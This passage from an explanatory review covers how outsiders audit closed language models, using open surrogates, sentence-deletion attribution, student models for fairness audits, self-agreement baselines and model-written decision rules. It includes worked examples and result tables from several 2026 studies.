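The methods in the previous section need a model's weights or internal values, which outsiders can't get for most widely used language models. Outsiders can only send text and receive text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. An auditor who wants to know why such a model gave an answer may therefore study a different model whose weights are public, and assume that the findings carry over. The public model serves as a surrogate only because researchers can look inside it. Nobody trained it to imitate the closed model, and it is no easier to interpret.

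### Do two models give the same answer for the same reasons?

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. The main one, BoolQ, has 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. For each question, they calculated

log-odds = log P("true") − log P("false")

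A positive value means the model favours "true". The calculation needs only two of the model's probabilities, so an outsider can do it. The team measured agreement between two models by r², the squared correlation between their log-odds, which ignores differences in scale.

To find out what an answer depends on, they used leave-one-out attribution, which deletes one sentence from the prompt and records how far the log-odds move:

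attribution of a sentence = log-odds with it − log-odds without it

Suppose the question is whether people can drive across a bridge, and the passage includes "The bridge closed to cars in 2010." If the log-odds of "true" are −3 with that sentence (a 5% chance) and +1 without it (73%), the sentence's attribution is the difference, −4.

The team could also compare internal measurements for five open models. The table gives the median r² between pairs of models on BoolQ. The first three rows cover all eleven models.

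| What the team compared | Access needed | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Token probabilities | 0.72 |
| Attributions, deleting a sentence | Token probabilities | 0.45 |
| Attributions, deleting a word | Token probabilities | 0.17 |
| Attention paid to each sentence | Internals | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change when a sentence is deleted | Internals | 0.84 |
| How far that change points towards "true" or "false" | Internals | 0.20 |

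Two models that agree on the answers can therefore depend on different sentences, and they differ even more in which words they depend on. Measurement noise explains little of this difference, because repeated measurements of the sentence attributions agreed at 0.91 or better. The choice of surrogate matters a great deal, since agreement on sentence attributions ranged from 0.03 for the worst pair to 0.83 for two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

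Across all tasks, answers agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. But part of that gap comes from how r² works. Suppose two models have average log-odds of +3 on questions where the answer is "true" and −3 where it is "false". Around those averages, each model's log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the two models' variations are unrelated. Their r² over all questions is still (9/13)², or 0.48, because both usually answer correctly. Attributions don't get this boost, because they are differences between two log-odds for the same question.

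When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose answer was "true", the gap nearly closed, with agreement of 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for attributions. On questions that both models got right, agreement was lower for answers (0.21) than for attributions (0.56). So models don't necessarily agree less about reasons than about how confident to be. The warning for auditors still holds, because a surrogate can match the closed model's answers well and explain less than half the variation in its attributions.

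### More access, less relevant evidence

On these measurements, an auditor who only deletes sentences would learn more about the closed model than one who can see inside a surrogate, a result the team calls the "access–validity inversion". Attention, which takes full access to measure, was almost the same in every model, but one model's average attention to a sentence accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Deleting sentences takes far less access and directly measures what changes the answer.

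The last two rows of the table suggest an explanation. A sentence's attribution depends on how much deleting it changes the model's final internal numbers, and on how far that change points towards "true" or "false". Models agree closely on the size of the change but hardly at all on how far it points towards either answer. Deleting a sentence can therefore change two models' internal numbers by similar amounts but move their answers by different amounts, or in opposite directions.

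The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention. Attention is never negative, but an attribution can be, so attention can't show which way a sentence pushes the answer. The figures also include sentences from the instructions and the question. For another model, the size of the internal change accounted for 11% of the variation in the size of the attributions across all sentences, but 43% across sentences from the passage alone. The team did not test stronger internal methods, such as replacing a model's internal numbers and observing the effect.

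A surrogate can still be useful for some prompts. The team used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the right one 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question or answer reached 63%. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether its explanation would carry over to GPT-4o.

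These results cover short classification answers, not the open-ended text that people mostly want from language models. They also exclude Claude and GPT-5 because those models don't provide token probabilities. An auditor could try to estimate the probabilities by repeating a question, but at log-odds of 7 the less likely answer comes up about once in 1,100 tries. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ can exceed 30, at which point the less likely answer would practically never appear.

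### How many queries a fairness audit needs

An auditor can train a student model on the closed model's answers instead of borrowing an existing model. Each answer requires a query, so it matters how many queries the student needs to become good enough. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured this for a fairness audit in *Audit Me If You Can*.

Their teacher was HateBERT, a small language model they had trained to score comments for hate speech. They had planted a bias in it by flipping training labels far more often for comments about Black people than for comments about white people. The teacher's AUC was about 0.14 lower for comments about Black people, and the audit had to find this gap. The student was a BERT model, closely related to the teacher.

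After a few hundred queries, the student's scores and rankings closely matched the teacher's, but the AUC gap calculated from the student's scores matched the true gap only after about 500 to 750. Before that, the calculated gap was often in the right direction but far from the right size.

The gap takes longer because it depends on details that barely affect average agreement. AUC depends only on how a model orders pairs of hateful and harmless comments. If the teacher scores two comments 0.50 and 0.52, an error of 0.03 on one of them can reverse their order and barely change average agreement. The gap also combines the errors from both groups, as this invented example shows.

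| | Comments about white people | Comments about Black people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's AUC | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Student's AUC | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The student can produce this result by ordering only 5% of pairs in each group differently from the teacher. It gets the direction of the disparity right but misses most of its size. This kind of error is plausible early on, because a student trained on few comments about one group tends to score them like the rest.

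The range of 500 to 750 comes from one small classifier with a large planted bias and a student of nearly the same design. A large commercial model may take more queries to copy, so auditors shouldn't treat the range as a general rule.

Hartmann and colleagues therefore train two students instead of one, and both must match every answer received so far to within a small tolerance. One maximizes the AUC gap and the other minimizes it, so the true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the comments on which the students disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

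The table gives the average number of queries needed to estimate the gap to within 0.02. Ordinary sampling here means drawing cases at random while keeping each group's share fixed.

| Audited model | True gap | Two students | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT with planted bias | 0.14 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02–0.045 | 340 | 1,748 |

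The reduction in queries is large in both cases, though its exact size is uncertain. For HateBERT, the 95% interval for ordinary sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. For GPT-4.1-mini, a tolerance of 0.02 is also loose, because the gap between men and women was hardly larger than that. An auditor checking whether any gap exists would need a tighter estimate.

The range between the two students is less dependable when the audited model is unlike them. It contained the true gap in 95% of checks on HateBERT but only 33% on GPT-4.1-mini, although it missed by less than 0.02 on average. Each audit took hours on a graphics processor, so the method suits auditors whose queries are expensive or limited. They still need the correct label and the group for every case.

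### When the teacher's answers vary

A teacher that samples its answers at random may answer the same prompt with "buy" one time and "sell" the next. A student that always gives the same answer to that prompt can't match the teacher every time, so raw agreement understates how well the student imitates it.

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, use the teacher's agreement with itself as the reference. If the teacher gives answer a to input x with probability p(a|x), then

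teacher's self-agreement = average over x of Σ p(a|x)²

student's agreement = average over x of p(s(x)|x)

where s(x) is the student's answer. The score is the second figure divided by the first. In this invented example, a trading model faces three situations equally often.

| Situation | Teacher buys | Teacher agrees with itself | Student's choice | Student agrees with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
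| Prices falling | 0% | 100% | Sell | 100% |
| Good news | 80% | 68% | Buy | 80% |
| Mixed news | 40% | 52% | Buy | 40% |
| Average | | 73.3% | | 73.3% |

In the second row, two draws from the teacher match if both are "buy" (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are "sell" (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The student scores 100% relative to the teacher, although its raw agreement of 73% looks poor.

The student is still not a perfect copy, because it always buys on mixed news, while the teacher more often sells. Selling there instead would raise its average agreement to 80% and its score to 109%. The best possible score for a student with fixed answers is therefore usually above 100%, and an auditor should report it alongside the student's actual score.

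Niu and colleagues applied the method to a simulated stock market in which 200 agents, all run by the language model deepseek-chat, read the news, write an analysis and then buy or sell. Their student, a small neural network, makes the same decisions without producing text. It is far cheaper to run than the teacher but no more readable. They measured the teacher's self-agreement by having it repeat 1,998 decisions about 20 times each.

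They measured agreement by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "buy" and "sell" decisions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. For the last column of the table, they subtracted that 50% from both models' scores before dividing.

| Condition | Teacher with itself | Student with teacher | Score | Score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start from the teacher's recorded analysis | 93.7% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 94% |
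| Each produces its own analysis | 78.6% | 72.5% | 92.3% | 79% |

The last column is more informative because it corrects for chance, and a student that always bought would score 53% in the first condition and 64% in the second. In the second condition, which is closer to practical use, the student's corrected agreement with the teacher is about a fifth lower than the teacher's agreement with itself.

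The two conditions also show that the reference depends on what counts as the same input. Most of the teacher's randomness comes from the analysis it writes, so holding the analysis fixed makes the teacher look much more consistent. An auditor has to test the teacher and student under the same condition and report which one.

This reference is expensive because the repeats took nearly 120,000 calls to the teacher. An auditor on a small budget could ask each question twice, since the share of matching pairs is a fair estimate of self-agreement. Finding the best possible score takes more repeats because the auditor needs to know which answer the teacher gives most often. The provider can also change a model between the original run and the repeats. Niu and colleagues reran 128 of the decisions four days later, and self-agreement changed by less than half a percentage point.

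### Letting the model write the rules

A language model can also be used once, to write a decision tree or short program that then judges every loan application or patient record in its place.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, do this in three steps:

1. The model reads the names and descriptions of the inputs, but no actual records. It writes 10 to 15 simple rules, such as "glucose below 125", and rates its confidence in each.
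2. A program arranges the rules into a tree with at most three or four levels. It starts with the rules the model was most confident in and uses a few labelled cases to choose among them.
3. The model reviews each path through the tree. If it is more than 70% confident that the outcome at the end is wrong, the program changes it.

In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 instead writes Python rules to predict which startup founders will succeed. A statistical test discards the weak rules, and a logistic regression combines the rest. The data cover 4,500 founders, of whom 9% succeeded. The table compares the written rules with language models that judged each founder individually.

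| Task | Measure | Written rules | Model judging each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from measurements such as age and blood glucose | Accuracy | 61.7% | 54.3% (same model) |
| Grading brain tumours | Accuracy | 76.0% | 85.5% (same model) |
| Startup founders | Precision | 37.5% | 30.0% (GPT-4o) |

Precision is the share of the chosen founders who succeeded. On the tumour data, the tree scored 9.5 points lower than the model it replaced. The model's accuracy there fell to 33% when Qiu and colleagues hid the names of the inputs and outcomes, so it had been using real knowledge. Hiding the names made no difference on the breast cancer data, so the model was using little knowledge on that task. The tree's lead there was about two patients in a test set of 30. The trees and the model's own judgements were also tested on different samples.

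The founder results are harder to interpret because GPT-5.2 wrote the rules and GPT-4o judged the cases. The closest available comparison is GPT-5, which reached about 59% precision when it judged founders itself but found far fewer of the successful ones. The F0.5 score combines precision with the share of successful founders found, giving precision more weight. The rules scored 25.0%, GPT-4o 25.7% and GPT-5 about 16%.

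But the figures for the rules are inconsistent. Mahesh and colleagues report that the rules found 16.3% of the successful founders. Combined with 37.5% precision, that would give an F0.5 of about 30%. They also filtered the rules using all 4,500 founders before testing, so the results are probably too favourable.

Neither team measured how often the written rules agree with the model's judgements. The rules are candidates for replacing the model, but they haven't been shown to describe how it decides.

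### What the rules make checkable

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and anyone can run them on thousands of cases without paying per query. An auditor can list the inputs the rules use, change one and see the effect, or count approvals by group. A doctor can see that one of Qiu and colleagues' diabetes trees checks only whether the patient's glucose is below 125.

Readers can also check how much evidence supports a rule. The most impressive rule for founders picks out those with cybersecurity experience, who succeeded 6.5 times as often as average. But it applies to only 0.38% of founders, or about 17 people, which is below the 1% minimum that Mahesh and colleagues set for keeping a rule.

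Rules like these need structured inputs. For free text, *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds trees from plain-language questions, such as whether a patient reports coughing up blood. A language model answers the questions for each new case. The table gives average accuracy over four small models, using each tree's best setting.

| Task | Tree of questions | Model reasoning step by step | Model shown labelled examples |
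|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 72.8% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Spam | 99.0% | 89.4% | 97.2% |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | 93.4% | 84.5% | 90.4% |
| Bank customers leaving | 65.2% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Film reviews | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.2% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the trees also learned from labelled examples. Asking a series of simpler questions still helped on four of the five tasks. But on tuberculosis, an ordinary decision tree based on word frequencies scored 78.8% without any language model. A reader of Grari and colleagues' trees can see which questions led to a decision but can't verify how the model arrived at each answer, and if the model misreads a symptom, the patient's case follows the wrong branch.

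### Biases the rules may inherit

Qiu and colleagues warn that their trees inherit the language model's biases. These enter at two steps, first when the model writes and ranks the rules, and again when it overrides outcomes that came from the labelled cases. In the main comparison, the program had only two labelled cases per outcome, so there was little evidence to correct the model's errors. However, removing the second step lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the diabetes data.

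A statistical test doesn't necessarily remove a bias, because the data can contain the same bias. One of the founder rules favours people who attended one of the world's top ten universities, and these people succeeded about twice as often as average. But success in the data includes raising more than $500 million. If investors prefer graduates of famous universities, the rule will pass the test even if those graduates' companies are no better.

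An auditor can see this rule and ask for its removal, which isn't possible with a preference hidden in a model's weights. But as with the credit models, removing it may change little if other rules, such as the one favouring founders who have worked in venture capital or private equity, pick out mostly the same people. Neither team reports its rules' errors by sex or race.
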